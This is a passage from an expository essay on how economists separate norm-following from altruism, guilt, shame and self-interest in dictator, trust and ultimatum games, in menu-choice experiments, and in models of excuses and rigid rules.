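where φ is sensitivity to norms and g is the cost of departing from them. If g is the square of the departure, the best choice is x = 1 + 1/(2φ), up to a limit of 2. A person with φ = 0.5 keeps everything, one with φ = 1 keeps three quarters of the pie, and one with φ = 5 keeps 55 percent.

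As the model predicts, people who obeyed the rule for longer gave more in dictator games and turned down more low offers in ultimatum games. They also returned a larger share in trust games, where one person sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to send back. They did not make higher offers in ultimatum games or send more in trust games, which is less surprising because those choices also depend on how people expect the other person to respond.

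The task might simply identify kind people. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov address this possibility with an experiment in which people could contribute to a common pool. They secretly grouped the strongest rule-followers together, and these groups kept up their contributions, while groups of rule-breakers soon stopped contributing. In mixed groups, individual rule-following did not predict contributions. They argue that kind people would have contributed more in any group, whereas people following a norm of conditional cooperation would stop when others did. This is a good argument against unconditional kindness, but it doesn't rule out people who are kind only to those who are kind to them. Someone eager to please the experimenter might also obey the rule and contribute generously.

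Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge that the score also can't separate differences in how much people care about norms (φ) from differences in how bad they think a departure is (g). If one dictator cares twice as much about norms as another but thinks a small departure is half as bad, both will keep the same amount.

### Why beliefs have to be measured too

The ultimatum game is one case where the same behavior could come from following a norm or from self-interest. Suppose someone with 10 units to divide offers 5. She may think an equal split is right, or she may expect the other person to reject anything less. If she thinks an offer of 3 has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, she expects 3.5 units from it, so she does better by offering 5, which she is sure will be accepted. If she thinks the chance is 90 percent, she expects 6.3 units, and offering 5 costs her 1.3. Her offer is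 the same in both cases, and a researcher can tell them apart only by learning what she expects.

The econometrician Charles Manski has argued more generally that choices alone don't separate what people want from what they believe, so researchers should ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. The worried egoist on the train, who overestimates the risk of inspection, is an example of this problem. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, took the same approach in repeated games where people might meet again. A choice in these games can reflect a person's values, their strategy and their opinion of the other player, so the researchers also asked participants to predict one another's choices. Other players never saw these predictions, so participants had no strategic reason to misstate them.

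#### A multiplier that only one player knows

Experimenters can sometimes fix beliefs instead of asking about them. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* explains that people in ordinary trust games commonly return about half of what they receive. This may be because they dislike inequality, or because they feel guilty about giving the investor less than the investor expects.

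Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated these motives with a hidden multiplier. The investor had 10 tokens and believed that the experimenter would multiply any investment by 4. In fact, the multiplier was 2 on a quarter of trials and 6 on another quarter. The recipient knew the true multiplier and knew what the investor believed. For an investment of all 10 tokens, the motives imply these returns:

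| True multiplier | Recipient holds | Avoids guilt | Avoids inequality | Does whichever is cheaper | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The design works because the multiplier changes what an equal split requires without changing what the investor expects. The experimenter can therefore make the exclusion restriction hold, which researchers observing fines and inspections can seldom do.

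Van Baar and colleagues fitted the choices of 57 recipients with the utility

U = Θπ − (1 − Θ) min(guilt + Φ, inequality − Φ)

Here π is the share of the multiplied investment the recipient keeps, Θ measures greed, and Φ measures how far the person leans toward one of the two moral concerns. Guilt is the squared distance from what the investor expects, and inequality is the squared distance from an equal split. When Φ is zero, only the smaller of guilt and inequality matters, so meeting either standard is enough and the person will choose the cheaper one.

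By this measure, 24 of the recipients avoided inequality, 5 avoided guilt, 21 did whichever of the two cost them less, and 7 were greedy. A repetition with 102 people gave a similar distribution. Van Baar and colleagues call the third group moral opportunists. In an ordinary trust game, these people would look like they split equally on principle, but they chose which principle to follow out of self-interest.

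The result depends on the model's assumption that every recipient believes the investor expects back half of what the investor thinks the recipient has. Recipients' reported beliefs matched this on average, but individuals may have differed. A guilt-averse recipient who thought the investor expected only 10 tokens back would return 10 at every multiplier, and the model would misclassify some of that guilt as greed.

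The hidden multiplier also does not separate a dislike of inequality from a norm of equal sharing. At all three multipliers, someone who returned half because they wanted both players to do well would behave the same as someone who returned half because that is the rule. Telling them apart would require a rating of each return at each multiplier.

#### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

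Beliefs also matter for Kantian morality, another moral motive that economists have modeled. A person with this motive puts some weight, κ, on the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do, and the remaining 1 − κ on the payoff they actually expect. An altruist instead adds the other person's payoff, weighted by α, to their own.

An altruist and a Kantian can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 1 and the other gets 9. Cooperating always costs a person 3 and gives the partner 5, so its value to an altruist is −3 + 5α. Its value to a Kantian is −3(1 − κ) + κ(6 − 4) = −3 + 5κ. Both expressions have the same form whatever the person believes the partner will do, so varying that belief would not separate the two.

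If mutual cooperation pays 7 instead of 6, beliefs start to matter. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. The value of cooperating is now −(3 − q) + α(5 + q) for the altruist and −(3 − q) + κ(6 − q) for the Kantian. The moral part of the motive grows with q for the altruist and shrinks for the Kantian, and at q = 0.5 the two again coincide. To estimate self-interest, social preferences and Kantian morality together, as the economists Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger set out to do, researchers therefore need games in which these motives have different effects and some way of knowing what players expect.

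### Varying the payoffs widely

An ordinary dictator game has a similar weakness, even though the other player does nothing. If a dictator keeps x of a fixed total T and the other person gets the rest, then for a dictator who is ahead, with an altruism weight of α and a dislike g of being ahead,

u = x + α(T − x) − g(2x − T) = (1 − α − 2g)x + constant

Choices reveal only the combination α + 2g. In the language of feature weights, altruism and dislike of inequality are collinear.

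Stanley and colleagues removed this link by drawing each of the four payoffs in a two-option dictator game at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 combinations. They then compared 476 utility functions. The best one had separate terms for a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt. On average, the 73 participants in the main experiment valued their own payoffs about three times as much as other people's.

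The estimates for individuals are harder to believe. About 27 percent of participants seemed to prefer that others got less, and 16 percent seemed to prefer getting less themselves. The participants were unpaid undergraduates, so some may have been careless or playing for fun.

Varying payoffs widely also doesn't isolate a norm. If the appropriateness of a choice depends only on who gets what, a flexible enough function of the payoffs will capture the norm's effect, and that effect will look like altruism or guilt. This is why Carpenter and Robbett's moderate altruists looked like altruists until the ratings were added to the model.

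In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025) varied the payoffs and also measured the norm. A participant could take a bonus and leave another person with nothing, or give it up so that the other person kept or recovered their points. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave the unselfish choice an average of 0.82 and the selfish one 0.26, and they largely agreed. But the people who faced the choice themselves were unselfish only 33 percent of the time, and individual rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

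The shared ratings therefore can't account for most of the differences between people. Lugrin and colleagues sorted participants into four types: some were always selfish, some were unselfish only when it required little sacrifice, some chose whatever produced the largest total, and some mainly avoided harming the other person. The last two types can both look like norm-followers when the unselfish act also produces the larger total, but they may choose differently when it doesn't.

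### Whether the ratings measure the norm

All of these estimates depend on the ratings, and raters might bias their answers in their own favor. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) tested for this in *Identifying social norms using coordination games* by collecting ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. The ratings did not differ by role. Krupka and Weber also report that foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match Americans than when they had to match people from home, and that the differences were consistent with what is known about the two countries' norms.

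Paying raters to match others keeps their ratings honest, but dictators can still deceive themselves about the norm. Carpenter and Robbett cite an experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues in which about 20 percent of participants distorted their beliefs about how common lying was when they knew they could later profit from lying. In the formula, the norm affects behavior only through the product w_norm N(a), so a dictator who had convinced themselves that the norm was half as strong would behave exactly like one who cared half as much about it. Telling both what others really think could change the first dictator's behavior but not the second's.

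People who give ratings after acting may also choose ones that excuse what they did. Krupka and Weber avoided this by using raters who never played the games, and Bašić and Verrina by collecting ratings weeks before play. Asking first could instead lead people to act generously to be consistent with their ratings. But personal norms still predicted behavior among participants who remembered the first session poorly, so consistency is unlikely to be the main explanation.

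A more serious objection is that people asked for their personal norm may just report what they would like to do. Bašić and Verrina reply that participants chose the action they had rated highest only 52 percent of the time, and that taking money and social norms into account improved predictions of their choices. In 13 percent of cases, the action with the highest personal rating also lay outside the range between the most profitable action and the most socially appropriate one, whereas someone who cared only about money and society's opinion would prefer an action within that range. These results show that the ratings are not simply a person's overall preferences. But they can't rule out that a generous person considers generosity right because she likes other people to do well. For her, the personal norm and the social preference may not be separate motives.

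A similar worry about social ratings is that raters were predicting behavior instead of judging it, but the results are evidence against this. In the standard dictator game, 83 percent of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only 15 percent of dictators chose it.

Accurate norm ratings may predict behavior well even if norms don't cause it. If something such as the sight of somebody losing money makes an action look bad to raters and feel bad to dictators, the ratings will fit the dictators' choices whether or not the dictators think about norms. The public treatment in Cologne is better evidence because it changed the influence of the social norm while the actions and payoffs stayed the same. Gächter and colleagues also provide better evidence with scenarios that varied how many others disapproved of jumping the light. Researchers could go further by showing some dictators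 in the bully game genuine ratings from a group that was relaxed about taking money, and showing others genuine ratings from a stricter group. If w_norm measures a causal influence, the dictators' choices should differ by about w_norm times the difference in ratings. But dictators might still read the ratings as a clue to how much the other person would mind, so kindness could produce the same difference.

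## Changing the options on offer, including a way to avoid the choice

A host offers a guest two slices of cake, and the guest takes the smaller one. When the host adds a third slice, larger than both, the guest takes the larger of the original two. The guest would like more cake but follows a norm against taking the largest slice, and the third slice makes the middle one acceptable. The economist Amartya Sen used examples like this to argue against the idea that people choose from a fixed ranking. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argues more generally that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it.

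No fixed ranking of slices explains both choices, because the first puts small above medium and the second puts medium above small. Random mistakes don't explain them either. Under noisily rational choice with a fixed reward,

P(medium) / P(small) = exp(β(R(medium) − R(small)))

and the large slice does not appear in this formula. Suppose that with two slices the guest takes the medium one a quarter as often as the small one, and with three slices four times as often. Let x be the value of the extra cake and k the cost to the guest of taking the largest slice. Then

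β(x − k) = −1.4

βx = 1.4

so k = 2x. The guest minds taking the largest slice twice as much as they want the extra cake, whatever β is. This is the inspection experiment in reverse, since the extra slice changes what the norm demands and is supposed to leave the selfish component alone.

That exclusion restriction can also fail, because people are drawn to middle options even when no norm is involved. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras costing about $170 and $240, and the two were equally popular. When a $470 camera was also on offer, 57 percent chose the middle one and 22 percent the cheapest.

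Adding an option can also change a choice by giving the person new information. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person has learned something about the house from the offer and need not be following a norm. Similarly, the guest at the table may just want to avoid looking greedy to people who might invite them again, so the reversal is evidence against a fixed selfish ranking of slices but not against selfishness in general.

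### Choice under an external norm

Economists often test whether someone is rational by checking whether their choices are consistent with each other. The guest is irrational by that test, which seems wrong. Bossert and Suzumura solve this by including the norm in the test.

A menu S is a set of available options, and C(S) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from it. A norm N is a list of pairs (S, x), each of which forbids choosing x from S. A(S) is the set of options in S that the norm permits, and it must always contain at least one option. The person's choices are rational given the norm if there is a ranking R such that, for every menu S, C(S) contains exactly the options in A(S) that R ranks at least as high as every other option in A(S).

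The norm forbids the guest to take medium from {small, medium} or large from {small, medium, large}. Choosing small from the first menu therefore reveals nothing about taste, because small was the only permitted option. Choosing medium from the second menu shows that the guest likes medium at least as much as small. Both choices are consistent with simply liking more cake.

Some patterns of choice still fail the test. Say that a person reveals x to be at least as good as y if they choose x from some menu where y was permitted. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a suitable ranking exists if and only if, on every menu, the person is willing to choose each permitted option that they have revealed to be at least as good as all the permitted options on that menu. If the ranking has to be transitive, the condition must also hold for chains of such comparisons. Suppose a guest would take only the small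 slice from {small, medium, large}, but only the medium one from {small, medium, huge}. The norm permits small and medium in both cases, so the guest has revealed each to be at least as good as the other, and would have to be willing to take either one from both menus to pass the test.

All this takes the norm as given. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, asks what happens if the observer has to infer the norm from the choices. Any choices are then rational under a norm that forbids everything the person did not choose. If the person chooses only one option from each menu, this norm is also compatible with every possible ranking, because it never leaves more than one permitted option to compare. It is the counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that returns the same policy for every reward.

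Less contrived norms can also make tastes hard to infer from choices. In another version of Sen's example, a guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. She may want an apple but think it rude to take the last. Yamamori suggests that she may instead prefer not to eat an apple but take one to avoid embarrassing her host, and that when only one is left she can decline it while appearing considerate of the other guests. Her choices therefore fit opposite tastes. Yamamori proves that choices determine the norm uniquely only under very strong conditions, which fail whenever a person picks exactly one option from every menu and some menu has at least two. He proposes limiting the norms an observer may consider, for instance to those that follow from some ethical ranking of the options. This limit is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

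An observer can also change who makes the choice. Sen describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to it himself. The chair is the same in both cases, so his reluctance must concern the act of taking it. This test requires knowing how the guest feels about being given the chair, and one way to find out is to see whether he would let the host decide.

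### Choosing between sets of options

Choices within a menu reveal how much a person prefers complying to not complying, but not whether they are glad that the question arose. Take two riders on a line without inspectors, each with a norm component worth 5 units. One feels 5 units of pride when she pays. The other feels 5 units of guilt when he doesn't. Both prefer buying a ticket by 2 units after the fare of 3, so they behave identically on the platform. Now suppose there is also a free bus, whose slowness costs 1 unit:

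| Rider | Train with a ticket | Train without one | Free bus | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proud of paying | 2 | 0 | −1 | Train |
| Guilty about evading | −3 | −5 | −1 | Bus |

The two riders' rewards on the platform differ by 5 units for every action. Potential shaping allows this kind of difference, and an observer cannot detect it from the riders' behavior on the platform, however long they are watched. The observer can detect it from their earlier choice between train and bus if the observer knows what the bus is worth to them.

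Dillenberger and Sadowski (2008), in *Ashamed to be Selfish, Second Version*, a working paper published in its final form in 2012, build a theory on choices like this. A person first chooses a menu of ways to divide money with a recipient, then chooses a division from that menu. The recipient knows only about the second choice. The value of a menu A is

V(A) = max [u(a) − g(φ(a), φ*(A))]

where the maximum runs over the divisions a in the menu. Here u(a) is the selfish value of a division, φ(a) is how well it meets the person's norm of fairness, and φ*(A) is the highest φ on the menu. The function g is shame. It is zero for someone who picks the fairest available option and grows as the choice falls further short of it.

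The selfish ranking is inferred from menus with a single option, where there is nothing fairer to reject and so no shame. One axiom says that people rank these menus by their own payoff alone. The norm ranking is inferred from cases where adding an option makes a menu worse. If someone prefers {a} to {a, b}, then b must be fairer than a by their own standard, because otherwise they could choose a from the larger menu without shame and be no worse off. Another axiom says that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A is also at least as good as the two combined, because merging menus can add shame but can't make any division more attractive.

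For example, let one menu contain only "keep all 10 units", and let a larger menu also contain "take 5 each". Here are four people who value their own money at face value:

| Person | Chooses from the larger menu | Value of the larger menu | Value of the smaller menu | Would pay to remove the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | Keeps 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Feels 3 units of shame for keeping everything | Keeps 10 | 7 | 10 | Up to 3 |
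| Feels 8 units of shame for keeping everything | Shares | 5 | 10 | Up to 5 |
| Gains 6 units from the other person's 5 | Shares | 11 | 10 | Nothing: would pay up to 1 to keep it |

An experimenter who recorded only the division would see two selfish people and two generous ones. The choice of menu shows that one of the generous people would rather not have had the option to give, and that one of the selfish people is more troubled by the norm than the other. Dillenberger and Sadowski identify a condition under which shame can lead to exactly the same choices as altruism when the experimenter records only the division.

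The person in the third row would pay to remove the generous option. Someone who paid to remove the selfish option would not fit the theory, because in this model removing a less fair option never improves a menu. Such a person might fear giving in to temptation and want to be held to the norm.

The identification depends on people feeling no shame about the first choice. That is plausible if shame means embarrassment in front of the recipient, who never hears about the menus. It is less plausible if people also care about how they see themselves, because paying to avoid being generous is unflattering even when the recipient doesn't know.

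### Paying to leave a dictator game

In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) asked a dictator to divide $10 with a stranger. Before the stranger heard anything, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never know that there had been a game. Someone who cares only about the final amounts, whether selfishly or generously, has no reason to accept, because a dictator who stays can keep the whole $10, or keep $9 and give the stranger $1.

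In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators left, and in the second, 9 of 21 did. The second study also had a private version, in which the stranger would never learn about the game and would receive any gift as though it were part of the pay for another task. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave the private version. The samples are small, and the true exit rate could easily be 20 percentage points above or below the observed 9 in 21, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two versions.

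In Dillenberger and Sadowski's terms, someone who leaves values the game at less than $9. The shame of keeping all $10 must therefore be worse for them than losing a dollar, and no gift would reduce that shame enough to make playing worth $9. The private version suggests that most of this shame depends on what the stranger would know.

That need not mean concern for reputation, since the stranger was anonymous and couldn't help or harm the dictator later. A considerate dictator might leave quietly to spare the stranger's feelings, because someone who has never heard of the game can't be disappointed by it, although a dollar given would do more for the stranger than a dollar spent on leaving. Those who left may also have felt that they were no longer breaking any norm, because on Bicchieri's definition a social norm depends on what others expect, and a stranger who doesn't know about the game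 expects nothing.

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door in the suburbs of Chicago for a field experiment reported in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob beforehand that gave the time of the visit. People who enjoy giving could then arrange to be home, while those who give only because they dislike saying no could avoid the request by going out.

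The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, and most of the missing donations were below $10, as would be expected if many people give small amounts to get out of an awkward conversation. These are net effects, so more people may have avoided the fundraiser than the figures show, because some eager donors may have stayed home to give.

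People may also avoid strangers at the door because they are busy. To allow for this, DellaVigna and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which visitors asked people to answer surveys of varying length and pay. From both experiments, they estimated that refusing to give cost a person the equivalent of $3.80 when the charity was local and $1.40 when it was from another state. These estimates depend on their model of how people value time and giving, but they concluded that the average household they approached would have been better off if nobody had come.

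### Choosing not to know

A person can also stay in the situation and avoid finding out what the norm requires. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang first had dictators choose between option A, which gave the dictator $6 and the other person $1, and option B, which gave each $5. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose B.

In a second version, A still gave the dictator $6 and B $5, but chance determined whether the other person's payoffs were the same as before or swapped, which made A better for both. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent didn't. When the payoffs were in fact the same as in the first version, 38 percent of dictators chose B, compared with 74 percent in the first version.

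An altruist who shared in the first version would have clicked to look in the second. Let α be the weight a person puts on the other's payoff. In the first version, they choose B if 5 + 5α is more than 6 + α, which means α is above 1/4. In the second version, an altruist who looks can expect 5.5 + 5α on average by choosing B when the interests conflict and A when they don't. One who doesn't look does best by choosing A, with an expected value of 6 + 3α. Looking is better if α is above 1/4, the same condition as for sharing in the first version. So if altruism had explained the 74 percent who shared, about 74 percent should have looked, and those with conflicting interests should then have chosen B as often as before.

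Some of this ignorance was due to inertia. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Zachary Grossman, 2014) found that 45 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 percent when they had to click either way, and only 3 percent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Inertia doesn't explain all of it, since a quarter chose ignorance even when it was no easier than learning the payoffs. But an observer who used only the original design would overstate how many people were looking for an excuse.

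*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho et al., 2025) reports a far larger experiment, with 7,978 people, about 400 in each country. It used three versions of a choice between a selfish and a generous division. People in one version knew the consequences and chose in private. In another, they could avoid learning the consequences, though finding out was free. In the third, they knew both the consequences and that the researchers would publish their choice online for all participants to see. A questionnaire about imagined offenses, such as lying or damaging property, measured whether each person was more prone to guilt or to shame.

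Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* that 60 percent of people made the generous choice when they had full information, compared with 41 percent when they could avoid that information. Making choices public had almost no effect, even on people prone to shame. Information had a stronger effect on guilt-prone people, but its effect was not stronger in guilt-prone countries.

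Molho and colleagues conclude that guilt, which people feel in private, contributes more than shame does to generosity towards strangers. The effect of information is well supported, but it is less certain that guilt explains it, because a kind but inattentive person would also be more generous when the screen showed the consequences. The questionnaire gives some support for guilt, though people prone to guilt may also care more about others.

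The result for shame seems to conflict with the dictators who paid to leave only when the stranger would know about the game, and with the public treatment in Cologne, where an audience made the social norm matter more. But the Cologne participants faced their audience in person, whereas those in the 20-country study appeared online to strangers under a pseudonym. Molho (2025), in *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, a short summary of the study, notes that an audience able to act on someone's reputation later might have a much stronger effect. So the study shows that a weak audience has little effect, but not how much everyday norm-following depends on the audiences people actually have.

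### What avoidance reveals about the norm

Paying to avoid a norm suggests that a person cares about it. A dictator who didn't care about fairness would stay in the game and keep $10, whereas one who pays a dollar to leave feels the norm strongly enough to want to escape it. The Ik, who repaired their roofs at night to avoid offers of help, are an extreme case of avoiding a norm.

Free avoidance is more ambiguous. A selfish person has no reason to click a button about someone else's payoff, so a refusal to look could mean indifference or discomfort. This table gives the behavior that each motive would lead to if it were strong and the only one besides money:

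| Motive | Shares when informed | Pays to leave if the other person would know of the game | Pays to leave if the other would never know | Looks at free information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | No reason to |
| Wants the other person to have more | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Is glad to follow the norm | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dreads the other person's disapproval | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what the other learns |
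| Wants to think well of themselves | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Not if ignorance feels innocent |

These experiments can't separate wanting the other person to have more from being glad to follow the norm, because both motives predict the same choices throughout. Separating those two takes the ratings and paired games described earlier. The experiments do help to separate both motives from dread of disapproval, which would lead people to take the exit only when the other person would otherwise know about the choice.

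Self-image is the hardest motive to identify. Leaving or staying ignorant protects someone's self-image only if they can do it without drawing conclusions about themselves, and people probably differ in how easily they manage that. Clicking past a button is easier to overlook than giving up a dollar, which may be why people often stay ignorant even in private, whereas almost nobody paid to leave the private game.

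Caviola and Faulmüller (2014) argue in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* that experiments in which giving falls when nobody relevant is watching invalidate the idea that people intrinsically care about others. On their account, people mainly pursue their own interest as long as they can appear fair to others and to themselves. This describes some participants well, but it goes too far as a claim about people in general, since 41 percent in the 20-country study chose generously even when they could easily have stayed ignorant. Also, a person who needs to appear fair to themselves has a motive that depends on the norm, even if it isn't an admirable one.

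Whether to count an unwelcome norm as part of the norm component depends on what the estimate is for. The norm predicts behavior well as long as people can't avoid the situations where it applies. A program could learn the norm as a penalty for violations or as a bonus for compliance, and it would behave identically in the settings it had learned from. But the penalty would give it a reason to avoid situations where the norm applied, just as some households avoided the fundraisers, while the bonus would give it a reason to seek those situations out.

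### Excuses and rigid rules

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of excuses with a sign that once stood on an Oxford college's lawn: "Please keep off the grass—unless you have a good reason." A rule like this avoids pointless sacrifices, but it also lets people cross for no good reason and claim that they had one, an excuse that an absolute ban removes.

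In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing normally costs γ, but with probability p a person is in hardship and it costs γ_H, more than the contribution is worth to everyone else. Observers see who contributed but not always why the others didn't. Someone who refuses under normal conditions is mistaken for a hardship case with probability ε. A series of partners then decide whether to trust the person with a benefit b, which the person can repay at cost c or keep. People differ in patience, δ, the weight they give to the next round relative to this one.

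Under a flexible norm, partners trust anyone who contributed or seems to have had a good reason not to. Refusing without a reason saves γ now and loses b in the next round with probability 1 − ε, the chance of being found out. A person contributes if δ(1 − ε)b is at least γ, which means that

δ ≥ γ / ((1 − ε)b)

Under a rigid norm, partners distrust everyone who fails to contribute. Refusing then loses b for certain, and the condition becomes

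δ ≥ γ / b

With γ = 0.5, b = 2 and ε = 0.3, the required patience falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Lie-Panis and colleagues call people whose patience lies between these values opportunists. They contribute only when no excuse is available.

The rigid rule changes what an observer can learn from compliance. Suppose c = 1, so that people repay trust if their patience is at least 0.5, and suppose one person in five is in hardship, with γ_H = 2. Under the rigid norm, people in hardship contribute only if their patience is at least 0.67. Take a town of 1,000 people: 100 with patience below 0.25, 100 opportunists, 100 between 0.36 and 0.5, 200 between 0.5 and 0.67, and 500 above that. Both norms can survive in this town, and they lead to these numbers:

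| | Flexible norm | Rigid norm |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 640 | 820 |
| Share of them who would repay trust | 88% | 80% |
| Refuse with a plausible excuse | 248 | 124 |
| Share of them who would repay trust | 56% | 32% |
| Refuse with no plausible excuse | 112 | 56 |
| Share of them who would repay trust | 0% | 0% |

More people contribute under the rigid norm, but contributing is weaker evidence that someone is trustworthy, because opportunists contribute too. Refusing with an excuse is stronger evidence against a person, since most of the patient people who would refuse in hard times under the flexible norm contribute under the rigid one. These differences also make each norm stable. Trusting someone is worthwhile if they will repay at least half the time, so partners are right to accept excuses under the flexible norm and reject them under the rigid one.

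Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that rigid rules will be more common among strangers and where excuses are easy to fake. They note, for example, that people more readily give up a seat to a woman in late pregnancy than to one in early pregnancy, whose need may be similar but is harder to see. The March 2026 draft contains no new data, and other theories also explain why groups under threat have stricter rules.

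Nobody in the model has a norm component. All 820 people who contribute under the rigid norm do so because they benefit from a good reputation. The model therefore shows that strict compliance with a strict rule is poor evidence of a felt obligation to conform. It doesn't show that real people lack that feeling, which Lie-Panis and colleagues acknowledge they left out.

The flexible norm offers a better test. In the model, people in genuine hardship never contribute under this norm, because everyone accepts their excuse and they would gain nothing by contributing. If someone knows that others would accept their excuse and complies anyway, reputation as the model defines it can't be the reason, but respect for the norm or kindness could be.
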